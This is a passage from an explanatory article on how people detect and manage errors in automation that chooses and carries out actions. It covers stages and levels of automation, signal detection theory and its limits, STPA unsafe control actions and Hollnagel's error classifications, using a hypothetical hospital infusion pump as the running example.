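# Managing the errors of automation that selects decisions and carries out actions

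## What is automation that decides and acts, and what is error management?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that a person would otherwise do. Examples include smoke detectors, aircraft autopilots and hospital infusion pumps. A smoke detector sounds an alarm, and the people who hear it decide how to respond. An autopilot works out which way the aircraft should turn and then moves the control surfaces. An error by a smoke detector gives people wrong information, whereas an error by an autopilot may turn the aircraft the wrong way before anyone can intervene.

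Most research on how people cope with such errors comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines to suit them. This research focuses on the operator, the person who supervises the automation and must step in when it goes wrong. A pilot flying on autopilot is an operator, and so is a nurse looking after a patient on an automatic pump.

### The four stages of automation

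Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four classes of function. The classes follow the rough order in which a person deals with a problem, so researchers usually call them stages:

- Information acquisition is sensing the world and filtering or highlighting what the sensors pick up.
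- Information analysis is combining that information into an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast.
- Decision selection is choosing or recommending what to do.
- Action implementation is carrying out the chosen action.

A hypothetical hospital system monitors patients recovering from surgery. It can flag low blood pressure, diagnose the cause, choose a treatment and set the pump that delivers it. The hospital could also buy a version that performs only the first one, two or three of these steps. The table shows what the nurse still does as each further step is automated.

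| Automation reaches | What the system does | What remains for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, information acquisition | Measures blood pressure and flags a low reading | Find the cause, choose a treatment and give it |
| Stage 2, information analysis | Combines the pressure with other readings and the patient's record, and reports bleeding or heart failure | Judge whether the diagnosis fits the patient, choose a treatment and give it |
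| Stage 3, decision selection | Chooses fluid for bleeding, or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat for heart failure | Judge the choice and set the pump |
| Stage 4, action implementation | Sets the pump and starts the infusion | Watch the patient and the pump, and take over if the treatment is wrong |

The diagnosis matters because the two causes need different treatments. Fluid helps a bleeding patient by replacing lost volume, but it can overload a failing heart and back up into the lungs. The heart drug does not replace the blood a bleeding patient is losing.

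By the last row, the nurse no longer does any of the original task. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that an operator in this position is left with two general kinds of task, monitoring the automated system and taking over from it. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. For instance, a nurse who wants to give a dose by hand now has to know whether the pump is about to give one too.

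Systems of this general kind are decades old. In the 1980s Reid and Kenny tried a computer that adjusted an infusion of nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in patients who had just come off a heart-lung machine. The computer controlled blood pressure better than a nurse adjusting the infusion by hand.

### Levels within a stage, and degree of automation

Each stage also has a level of automation, which is how much of that stage's work the machine does, from none to all. At stage 1, a monitor that displays every reading has a low level of automation, and one that shows only abnormal readings has a higher level. At stage 2, a system at the low end might show a trend line, and one at the high end might state a single diagnosis.

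For decisions there is an older and finer scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 and which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, restates in its review of automation in aviation. It has ten levels. In the hospital they would run as follows:

1. The software offers no help, and the nurse decides and acts alone.
2. It lists all the possible treatments.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
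4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the nurse approves.
6. It gives the nurse a limited time to veto the treatment, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead at once and informs the nurse afterwards.
8. It goes ahead and informs the nurse only on request.
9. It goes ahead and informs the nurse only if its own rules call for that.
10. It decides and acts without reference to the nurse.

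The small change from level 5 to level 6 has a large effect on a busy ward. Suppose the nurse is with another patient when the automation recommends an infusion. At level 5, the infusion does not start until the nurse comes back and approves it. At level 6, it starts while the nurse is away, so a wrong choice goes ahead unless an alert operator stops it.

From level 5 upwards, the scale mixes choosing with doing, since each level describes both who makes a decision and how it gets carried out. Critics also object that a single scale can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. The four stages help to separate choosing from doing, and a designer can set the level of automation for each stage independently. A hospital might automate diagnosis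 completely and leave treatment to a doctor, or let the doctor type in a diagnosis and have software choose the treatment.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a tool for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. They evaluated any proposed design first by its effects on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Later researchers who wanted to compare how automated different designs were across experiments combined stages and levels into a single ranking, the degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it has a higher level of automation within a stage, automates a later stage, or both.

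We can rank versions of the hospital system by giving each one four numbers, one per stage, with 0 for manual, 1 for partly automated and 2 for fully automated. A system that only flags low pressure is (2, 0, 0, 0). One that also diagnoses is (2, 2, 0, 0), one that adds a recommended treatment is (2, 2, 1, 0), and one that does everything is (2, 2, 2, 2). Each ranks above the one before it because it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one or more.

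The rules can't determine whether (2, 2, 0, 0) or (2, 0, 1, 0) is more automated. The first system makes the whole diagnosis but suggests no treatments. The second leaves the diagnosis to the nurse and then suggests a few treatments. The first has the higher level, but the second reaches the later stage. Ranking them would require measuring how much a step in level is worth against a step in stage, and no accepted measure exists. Degree of automation is therefore an ordinal scale. Like finishing places in a race, it puts systems in order but doesn't show how far apart they are.

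### Error management, automation errors and automation failures

Automation is never perfectly reliable, so somebody has to deal with its errors. This work is called error management, which McBride, Rogers and Fisk define in their 2014 systematic review as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. In the hospital, the nurse has to notice that the treatment is not helping, work out why, and correct the problem. The aim is recovery, which means returning the system (here, including the patient) to a safe state.

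The review found that the process was poorly understood. It sorted the variables that affect it into four groups: automation, person, task, and "emergent" variables. The reliability of the diagnostic software would belong to the first group, the nurse's training to the second, and the harm a wrong infusion can do to the third. Emergent variables arise when the other three interact. Workload is an example, because the same pump may be easy to supervise on a quiet night and very hard to supervise when the ward is full.

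An automation error occurs when the automation is running but its output or action does not fit the true state of the world. An automation failure occurs when the automation stops working or loses a function, as when the pump's motor seizes. Suppose instead that a patient with heart failure on her record is bleeding internally after an operation. The software gives her history a lot of weight, so it reports heart failure and chooses the heart drug, and the pump delivers exactly the dose it was instructed to give. This is an error, because the patient is getting the wrong treatment even though every component is working as its makers intended.

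A seized motor usually sets off an alarm or leaves a blank screen, though some failures give no obvious sign, such as a sensor that freezes on its last normal reading. The misdiagnosis produces the same steady display as a correct diagnosis, so the nurse needs evidence from outside the automation to catch it, such as a surgical drain filling with blood.

Many authors use "automation failure" more broadly, for both events and for cases where someone uses a function in circumstances it was never meant for. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that researchers have not explained the term enough, and that definitions which are too narrow or too broad limit what models of human performance can explain. They use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definitions. The choice of definition matters in practice because results from an experiment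 that tests only what happens when automation shuts down may be a poor guide to how a nurse will respond to a pump that is smoothly delivering the wrong drug.

### Situation awareness, complacency and return-to-manual performance

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A nurse may know that a patient's blood pressure is low (the first part) without realising that the patient is bleeding (the second) or will soon go into shock (the third).

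Complacency is checking automation too little because it has usually been right. In a 1987 analysis cited by MITRE, Earl Wiener named workload and fatigue as the critical problems of systems with no automation, and boredom, complacency and loss of skills as those of fully automated systems. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on supervising intelligent machines, describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as the automation becomes more reliable. The same concern now extends to artificial intelligence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes harms including false legal accusations and deaths to excessive reliance on automated systems.

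Return-to-manual performance is how well an operator does the task by hand after the automation has stopped. For the nurse, it would be how quickly and accurately they can bring the patient's pressure back up with the automatic system switched off. The measure applies most directly to failures, when someone clearly must take over. In an automation error, the nurse first has to discover that there is a reason to take over.

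### Why a wrong action differs from wrong information

People can judge wrong information before they act on it, but by the time they can judge a wrong action by the automation, it has already changed the situation. The case of the bleeding patient illustrates this difference.

Suppose first that the hospital has bought only stages 1 and 2. The screen shows a diagnosis of heart failure. The nurse looks at the patient, sees the blood in the drain, rejects the diagnosis and calls the surgeon. The error has wasted perhaps a minute, and the patient's condition is the same as it would have been without the software. If the system also recommends the heart drug but cannot start the pump, the nurse has to reject both a diagnosis and a recommendation, and may be more inclined to accept them, but can still refuse before the patient receives the drug.

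With all four stages automated, the nurse may arrive ten minutes into the infusion. By then the patient has lost more blood and received a drug she did not need. Her pulse and blood pressure reflect both the bleeding and the drug, so they are harder to use for diagnosis. If the drug has raised her blood pressure a little, the treatment may even appear on the display to be working. Stopping the pump ends the infusion but does not reverse the blood loss or remove the drug already given. The nurse has to treat the original bleeding while allowing for the drug's effects, and has less time to do it.

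The contrast between wrong information and wrong actions has limits. Wrong information does harm when people believe it, and if a monitor never flags a low reading, the nurse has nothing to judge. Some wrong actions are also easy to reverse. For example, a pump that starts the correct fluid slightly too slowly needs only a small adjustment. The time between the machine's choice and its effect, and how far that effect can be undone, matter as much as the stage of automation.

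Actions can also be wrong in more ways than alerts can. An alarm for low blood pressure either sounds or stays silent, so its only possible errors are a false alarm and a miss. The pump can deliver the wrong drug, the right drug at ten times the dose, or the right dose half an hour late.

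## Why do "miss" and "false alarm" not cover a wrong decision or action?

The terms miss and false alarm come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer decides, from uncertain evidence, whether something is present. David Green and John Swets gave the theory its standard form in a 1966 book, and human factors researchers later applied it to alarms by treating the machine as the observer. The theory suits alarms very well but is less suited to a machine that chooses and delivers a treatment, though some of the usual reasons given for this are much stronger than others.

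### Signal detection theory

Suppose hospital software checks 1,000 patients for internal bleeding after surgery, and 100 of them are bleeding. For each patient, the software either raises an alert or stays silent. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Bleeding (100 patients) | Not bleeding (900 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 90 |
| Silence | Miss: 10 | Correct rejection: 810 |

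Errors occur because patients with and without a condition can show the same signs. Software that detects bleeding, for example, might combine pulse, blood pressure and drain output into a single score. Bleeding patients tend to score higher, but a dehydrated patient may score high without bleeding, and a fit young patient may bleed for some time before the score rises. In the simplest form of the theory, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out in a short primer, the scores of patients with and without the condition form two overlapping distributions. The software alerts whenever a score is above a threshold, called the criterion.

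Sensitivity is how well the software separates bleeding patients from the others. The usual measure is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. If both distributions are bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The hit rate here is 90 out of 100, and z(0.9) is 1.28. The false alarm rate is 90 out of 900, and z(0.1) is −1.28. So d′ is about 2.56. Software that only guessed would have a d′ of 0.

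The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. Only 10% of the patients who are not bleeding set off an alert, yet half of the 180 alerts are false, because those patients outnumber the bleeding ones nine to one. The share of false alerts rises as the event becomes rarer. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were bleeding, the same software would produce 9 hits and 99 false alarms, so 11 of every 12 alerts would be false. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

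Lowering the criterion catches more bleeding patients but also raises more false alarms, and it does not make the software better at telling which patients are bleeding. The alerts that Wickens and Colcombe gave to student pilots show this. At a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and sounded for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. At a lower threshold, it caught 42 of 46 and sounded for 16 of 34. Sensitivity hardly changed, since d′ was 1.33 at the neutral threshold and works out at about 1.4 at the lower one.

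The best criterion depends on how common the event is and what each outcome costs. For any score, divide the likelihood of that score in a bleeding patient by its likelihood in a patient who is not bleeding. If correct responses cost nothing, the software keeps the average cost lowest by alerting whenever this ratio is above

β = [P(no event) / P(event)] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

where P is probability and C is cost. In the example, the first fraction is 900/100, or 9. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, β is 1, which puts the criterion exactly halfway between the two averages and gives the results in the table above. Other costs call for other criteria, and software with the same d′ would then perform as follows:

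| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 66 | 34 | 15 | 885 | About 4 in 5 |
| 9 times as high | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 1 in 2 |
| 50 times as high | 97 | 3 | 243 | 657 | About 3 in 10 |

Designers usually assume that misses are worse than false alarms, so they set the alarm threshold low. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* applies the same reasoning to AI that checks pills. A false alarm causes a minor disruption, whereas a miss could send a patient home with the wrong drug.

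### What the two categories explain

Counting misses and false alarms separately can reveal effects that a single reliability figure hides. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people drive a simulated farm vehicle while an automatic system warned them of deer in the way. They also had to keep a drifting square centred by hand. They could see the view ahead only while holding down the space bar, so each press showed that they were checking the automation. The hour-long session was divided into 240 equal periods, and the system was wrong in 11 of them, making it 95.4% reliable for everyone. Half of the participants had ten false alarms and one miss, and the other half had ten misses and one false alarm. Participants lost one acre of crop for each error they failed to catch, whichever kind it was.

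Among the 120 adults in the main experiment, those who had experienced false alarms looked outside more often while a warning was showing, and those who had experienced misses looked more often while the system was silent. The type of error accounted for about a third of the variation in checking during warnings and about a sixth during silence. These habits took time to form. Among younger adults whose errors came throughout the hour, the two groups differed during silent periods in the first half hour, but did not differ during warnings until the second.

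Other researchers describe the same pattern with two terms from Joachim Meyer. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. If so, a designer who knows which error a system tends to make can predict when its operators will be busiest. A nurse whose monitor tends to give false alarms will lose time when it sounds, while a nurse whose monitor tends to miss problems will keep checking it when it is silent.

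The separation between compliance and reliance is not perfect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to do a joystick task while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. For two of the four groups, an alarm for the gauge was right on only 60% of trials. The alarm's errors were all false alarms in one of these groups and all misses in the other. The false-alarm group was worse at identifying real gauge failures, with a d′ of 2.04 against 2.61. Its joystick performance was also worse than that of a group with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent, so false alarms damaged reliance as well as compliance.

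Researchers need the categories of miss and false alarm to ask which error is worse overall, but they have not settled the question. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots detected conflicts more accurately and flew better with four false alarms to every miss than with equal numbers, although they complied less with the alerts. Findings on trust also conflict. Sanchez's participants gave higher trust ratings after false alarms than after misses, but Sanchez cites experiments that found the opposite. The answer probably depends on how harmful each error is, how hard it is to check the alarm and how many errors people encounter.

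### When there are more than two options

Sanchez regards misses and false alarms as the two errors that automation can make in decision selection as well as information analysis. This is reasonable for the farm vehicle, because its "AVOID" warning both reported a deer and recommended a manoeuvre, and the only alternative was to drive on.

Many decisions offer more choice. A patient recovering from surgery may be stable, bleeding or in heart failure, and the software may choose no treatment, fluid or the heart drug. The table now has nine cells:

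| Software chooses | Stable patient | Bleeding patient | Patient in heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Correct | Bleeding goes untreated | Heart failure goes untreated |
| Fluid | Needless fluid | Correct | Fluid may overload the heart |
| Heart drug | Needless drug | Lost blood is not replaced | Correct |

Six of the cells are errors. With *n* conditions and one correct treatment for each, there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible errors, so ten conditions would give 90. The terms "miss" and "false alarm" also become ambiguous. If the software gives the heart drug to a bleeding patient, someone counting decisions about fluid would record that wrong choice as a miss, while someone counting decisions about the heart drug would record it as a false alarm.

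Signal detection theory can still be used when there are many options, even though the labels "miss" and "false alarm" no longer fit. The theory already covers telling two things apart as well as detecting one. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of judging whether an ambiguous face is happy or angry. Mathematicians have also extended the theory to evidence with several dimensions, which allows for more than two categories. The extension needs more data, because the software may be good at telling bleeding from heart failure but poor at telling either from a stable patient. Three conditions make three pairs to tell apart, and ten make 45.

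### Size, timing, target and order

Software can send the right drug to the wrong patient. If it sends an order for bed 4 to the pump at bed 5, one patient goes without a drug she needs and another receives a drug he does not need. A two-by-two table would show one miss and one false alarm, but not that a single mix-up caused both. A system can also do harm by carrying out the right steps in the wrong order, for example by starting one drug before stopping another that had to be stopped first.

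Size is a more basic difficulty because it varies continuously. Suppose the right rate for a drug is 10 millilitres an hour. If the table records only whether the drug was running when the patient needed it, 12 and 100 millilitres an hour both count as hits. A researcher could instead count any rate more than 10% off as an error. Then 12 and 100 would count equally as errors, although 12 is probably harmless and 100 could kill.

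Even with plain warnings, timing can make "miss" and "false alarm" hard to apply. Sanchez describes a 2001 driving study in which Gupta, Bisantz and Singh tested a skid warning system. They counted a warning that came much too soon as a false alarm and one that came too late to help as a miss. Sanchez objects that neither label fits, because a false alarm is a warning when there is no risk of a skid, and a miss is the absence of a warning when there is a risk. The objection is correct, but the researchers had a reason for stretching the terms, since a driver who hears a warning too late to react is no better off than one who hears nothing.

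Continuous action also makes it hard to count correct rejections. Sanchez divided the hour into 15-second periods because every warning lasted 15 seconds. This gave 179 correct rejections and a false alarm rate of 5.3% for the group that had ten false alarms. Scoring the same hour in 5-second periods, while still counting each warning once, would triple the correct rejections and lower the false alarm rate to 1.8%, even though the system hadn't changed. An infusion pump that adjusts its rate all day has no natural periods, so its false alarm rate, and therefore d′, would depend on the period length the researcher chose.

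### Errors between the stages

A system that diagnoses, chooses and acts can go wrong at any of those steps. It may diagnose bleeding correctly but choose the heart drug because of a programming mistake, or choose fluid correctly but deliver it through a blocked line. Suppose each of the three steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All three will then go right for about 86% of patients. A table of final outcomes would show the other 14% but not which step to repair.

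Occasionally two errors cancel out. The software might mistake bleeding for heart failure and order the heart drug from a pump that a technician has loaded with fluid by mistake. The patient gets the right treatment, and the table records a hit.

One remedy is to make a separate table for each stage, which works for any system that records its conclusion at each step. But whoever fills in the tables has to decide what to judge each step against. When the software diagnoses the bleeding patient with heart failure and chooses the heart drug, the drug fits the diagnosis but is wrong for the patient. An engineer looking for the fault would call the choice of drug correct and blame the diagnosis, while the nurse still has to treat the choice as an error.

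### When the action changes the facts

Someone has to know the true state of the world to fill in any of these tables. An alarm usually doesn't change that state before someone can check it. If the software reports bleeding, a scan can show whether the report was right.

Treatment can remove the evidence needed to tell a hit from a false alarm. Suppose the software suspects early bleeding and starts fluid at once, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The patient may have been bleeding and the fluid made up for the loss, or there may have been no bleeding. The first would be a hit and the second a false alarm, but the pressure readings would look the same. Misses are much easier to see in these readings, because an untreated patient who is bleeding gets worse.

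This problem has partial solutions. A scan may still find the bleeding after treatment has begun. A trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment or no treatment can show whether the software's actions do good on average, but not which of them were mistakes. In a simulator, the experimenter knows the truth because they created it, which is one reason laboratory studies can use the categories so cleanly.

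An action can also cause the event it was meant to prevent. In Sanchez's experiment, participants learned that false alarms came from obstacles near the vehicle's path but not in it. If someone obeyed a false alarm, the vehicle steered off its path and into the obstacle, and the screen displayed a collision message, as it did when someone hit a deer after a miss. Sanchez designed the task this way so that the two errors would have equally bad consequences. But a person looking only at collisions could not have told whether the system had detected too little or too much.

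A statistical problem also arises because each dose a patient receives can affect what the next one should be. If the pump gives too much at noon, the right dose at one o'clock changes, and a second wrong dose may follow from the first. In the first example, an error with one of the 1,000 patients had no effect on the next. The standard formula for d′ does not account for dependence between doses. Accounting for it requires a model of how the patient responds to the drug over time, which signal detection theory does not supply.

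### When the right choice depends on values

A diagnosis is right or wrong as a matter of fact, even if nobody finds out for days. Whether a recommendation is right may also depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Consider a patient who has a disease with probability *p*. Treating the patient does harm if the disease is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(unneeded), where C(unneeded) is the cost of an unneeded treatment. Not treating has an expected cost of *p* × C(untreated), where C(untreated) is the cost of leaving the disease alone. Treatment is the better choice when it has the lower expected cost, which happens when

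*p* > C(unneeded) / [C(unneeded) + C(untreated)]

Two people can agree on every medical fact and still make opposite choices about treatment. Suppose the probability of disease is 0.3. Someone who considers an untreated illness twice as bad as a needless treatment would choose treatment only if the probability were above 1/3, so they decline it. For someone who considers it four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, so they choose treatment.

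Now suppose the software uses the four-to-one ratio and the doctor uses the two-to-one ratio. Their choices will differ for every patient whose probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.33. If 100 patients each have a probability of 0.3, the software treats all of them, and 70 turn out not to have needed it. Counting each needless treatment as 1 unit of harm, the total is 70. Treating nobody would have left 30 patients ill, which is 120 units of harm by the software's ratio and 60 by the doctor's. The software therefore made the right choice by its own ratio and the wrong one by the doctor's, and no later test result can settle which ratio is correct. The doctor may well conclude that the software is unreliable, even if its probabilities are perfect.

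This argument explains why people reject sound recommendations, but it does not show that signal detection theory fails, because the theory's criterion already includes values. The treatment rule and the formula for β are equivalent. The treatment rule sets a threshold for the probability of disease given the evidence, and β sets a threshold for the strength of that evidence. In the bleeding example, a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the software alerted whenever the probability of bleeding rose above 1/10.

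Alarms therefore contain value judgements too, even though they only give information. A nurse who thought false alarms more harmful than the designer did would want a higher threshold, and would find the alarm as annoying as the doctor finds the treatment software. Only a system that reports a probability, such as "30% chance of bleeding", leaves the person reading it to weigh the harms. The disagreement is more serious when automation acts, because a pump may treat the patient according to the designer's values before anyone can object.

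### Systems that only act or hold back

Some later-stage automation has only two options, and the table fits it fairly well. Automatic emergency braking is the clearest example. A hazard is either in front of the car or not, and the car either brakes or doesn't. Braking for a hazard is a hit, and braking for a shadow on an empty road is a false alarm.

*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports an experiment on this choice. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated suburb in a partly autonomous car whose braking system missed hazards, worked perfectly, or braked when there was no hazard. Drivers were more vigilant when the system was less sensitive, and they coped better with a potentially fatal failure. This agrees with Sanchez's finding that people who have experienced misses keep checking while the automation is silent. It does not mean that designers should build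 in misses, because a braking system that misses a hazard creates the danger that the vigilant driver then has to deal with.

Defenders of the theory can also point out that it has never been only about information. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* describes perceptual decisions as a way of choosing what to do, giving the example of an animal that hears branches crack and must react differently to a predator than to one of its own kind. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, likewise argue that the theory can assess decisions that few people would call perceptual.

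These replies work for the decision to brake, but the braking itself also has a force and a starting time. A car that brakes half a second too late for a real hazard is counted as a hit, even though it may still strike the pedestrian. The difficulty about changed facts also returns outside the simulator. If the car stops and nothing happens, investigators may need camera or radar records to find out whether there was a hazard.

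### Wrong advice and missing advice

If the categories for alarms do not carry over, the findings about alarms may not either. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, with an aid that helped people run a simulated process control system. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then went wrong without warning. Its advice disappeared for one group and was incorrect for another. A control group had no aid. Earlier studies had compared the two errors, but participants expected one kind more than the other, so the effect of the error could not be separated from the effect of the expectation.

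While the aid was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Missing advice and incorrect advice both reversed these gains, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose advice disappeared took longer and lost some accuracy, which the researchers attributed to complacency. People who got incorrect advice tended to follow it. This tendency is known as automation bias, and human factors researchers call the resulting mistakes commission errors.

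Missing advice resembles a miss, since in both cases the operator gets no help when help is needed. Incorrect advice differs from a false alarm because it can give the wrong cause of a real problem, whereas a false alarm reports a problem that does not exist. Repeated false alarms reduce trust until people respond slowly or not at all, but incorrect advice did harm the first time it appeared, because people had come to trust the aid when it was right. A designer who treated incorrect advice as a kind of false alarm might try to make operators more willing to follow the aid, when they needed a reason to doubt it. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when its confidence is low.

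The aid in the experiment only gave advice, so the results have limited relevance to automation that acts. But they show that people's performance was strongly affected by a difference that the terms "miss" and "false alarm" cannot describe.

The claim that later stages do not fit the two categories is therefore right about the labels but only partly right about signal detection theory, which underlies them. The theory can accommodate more options with a bigger table, and different values with a different criterion. It is much less useful when the size and timing of an action matter, or when the action changes the condition of the patient before the next decision. Someone investigating a wrong infusion needs to know which drug the pump gave, to whom, how fast and when, and the patient's condition before it started.

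## How else can errors of decision and action be classified?

Safety engineers and human factors researchers have devised several classifications that record more than whether an error was a miss or a false alarm. Some describe what was wrong with the action, such as its timing or size. Others describe how the error arose, such as from a faulty sensor or a display that did not show what the machine was doing. Both are useful because a pump can start too late for many reasons, and one faulty sensor can make it start too late, run too long or not start at all.

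### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous behaviour in a system, ideally before engineers have settled the design. The analyst first draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018). In the hospital, the software is a controller, starting an infusion is a command, and the blood pressure reading is feedback.

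The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. A control action is a command, and it is unsafe if it will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst conditions. Not giving a command can be unsafe too. There are four types, and the pump could produce any of them:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The pump gives no fluid to a patient who is bleeding |
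| Given when harmful | The pump gives fluid to a patient whose heart is failing |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The pump starts fluid for a bleeding patient only after she has gone into shock |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pump goes on giving fluid after replacing the lost volume, and overloads the heart |

All four rows concern the same command, so the analyst has to state the context each time. The handbook's main example is an automatic brake controller on an airliner. Braking is necessary after landing, but braking during take-off could send the aircraft off the runway. A full entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. For the second row, it might read, "The pump gives fluid while the patient is in heart failure, and fluid builds up in the lungs."

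The second type includes wrong amounts and wrong directions. The brake controller may brake too weakly after landing, or harder on one side than the other, which turns the aircraft. A pump that delivers the right drug at ten times the intended dose makes the same type of error. The analyst still has to decide where the danger begins. In the brake example, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" ("to be determined") instead of the number of seconds after which braking would be too late.

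The same danger can also fall under different types in different designs. When an infusion pump runs too long, the error is a command applied too long if one command lasts for the whole infusion, but a stop command given too late if the pump has separate commands for starting and stopping. The analysis covers the danger either way, but counts of each type are a poor basis for comparing two pumps.

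The first two types resemble a miss and a false alarm, but the analyst judges them by the harm they could do. Giving a healthy patient a little unneeded fluid would be a false alarm but not an unsafe control action. A dangerous infusion stays on the list even if the nurse would probably stop it in time. Leveson and Thomas likewise list a failure to brake even though the pilots have a separate manual system, because in the worst case that system may not work either. This approach stops designers from dismissing an error because they expect an operator to catch it. However, the list does not show how likely each error is or how often operators catch it.

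Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command can only be wrong in content, timing or duration. But an analyst can consider all four types and still fail to think of a context in which an infusion would be dangerous.

The next step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists late or missing feedback, faulty sensors, conflicting commands from another controller, and a wrong process model (the controller's internal picture of what it controls). The software that mistook bleeding for heart failure had a wrong process model.

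### Hollnagel's observable error forms

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel studied errors by people, but his categories can describe a machine's actions too. He borrowed two terms from biology. The phenotype of an error is the form in which an observer sees it, and the genotype is its cause. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, lists the nine basic phenotypes that Hollnagel published in 1993. Each is a departure from a plan:

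- starting an action too early, or too late
- finishing an action too soon, or too late
- leaving an action out
- doing an action that should come later
- going back to an action already done
- repeating the last action
- doing something unplanned.

Suppose a pump is meant to stop one drug, flush the line and then start another. If it starts the second drug before flushing the line, it has done an action that should come later. If it then goes back and flushes the line, the two errors together form a reversal, one of several compound forms. An engineer could find either form in the pump's log without knowing the cause. A tester could apply the nine forms to each of the three steps, which gives up to 27 faulty sequences, although some make no sense, such as going back from the first step. Bolton describes researchers using the phenotypes in both ways, to detect errors and to generate them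 in models of a task.

Hollnagel's later method, the *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* of 1998, classifies errors under eight headings: timing, duration, sequence, object, force, direction, distance and speed. If software sends the order for bed 4 to the pump at bed 5, the error fits under "object". An STPA analyst would write a separate entry for each patient, but in CREAM the mix-up is a single error, the right action on the wrong object.

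The headings were meant to replace a much simpler division. Nuclear engineers sorted operators' errors into omissions, where someone fails to act, and commissions, where someone acts wrongly in any way, not just by following wrong automated advice. Hollnagel (2000), in *Looking for errors of omission and commission*, objected that this division does not distinguish how an error appears from what caused it. He added that one event can be classified in more than one way, and that errors other than omissions are too varied to form a single category. In a simulator experiment, 68% of the predictions made with his own error modes were correct. He considered this good enough to recommend the method, but the experiment tested predictions about people, so it is not evidence that the method would predict a pump's errors equally well.

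Hollnagel's forms require a plan to compare the action with, which is a serious limitation when the automation chooses the plan. When the software misdiagnoses the bleeding patient and the pump delivers the heart drug as ordered, the pump has followed the software's plan correctly but has left out the fluid and added a drug compared with the surgeon's plan. An investigator using Hollnagel's forms must therefore decide whose plan to use, whereas an STPA analyst judges the action by the harm it could do.

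Separating the form of an error from its cause can also help investigators avoid arguments about blame. *Manual for DREAM Version 3.2* (Ljung Aust, Habibovic and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of CREAM for road accidents. The manual recommends that investigators first classify the loss of control in physical terms, such as speed or direction, because this makes it easier to set aside the question of fault. They then trace contributing factors, possibly including the driver's fatigue, poor maintenance or an obstructed view.

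### Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy

Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy based on how failures arise in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, to help researchers simulate a wider range of failures in experiments. They use "failure" broadly, to include automation that is running but doing the wrong thing. The entries in the taxonomy are mechanisms, which they later described as characteristic patterns of system behaviour in an unfolding event. They distinguish a mechanism from the root cause of the event and from its effects on the operator.

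The taxonomy has four groups:

- **Elementary automation failures** are isolated losses of function. The pump loses power, or its motor seizes.
- **Systemic automation failures** arise from the way that equipment, software and functions work together. A badly set-up sensor reports low pressure, and a pump in perfect order gives fluid that the patient does not need.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns** come from a design that does not suit the people using it. The pump changes to a different mode without showing the change on its screen.
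- **Human and organisational slips and misconceptions** include switching automation off by accident and using it without enough training.

Skraaning and Jamieson treat the first three groups as problems that automation brings about, and keep the fourth apart.

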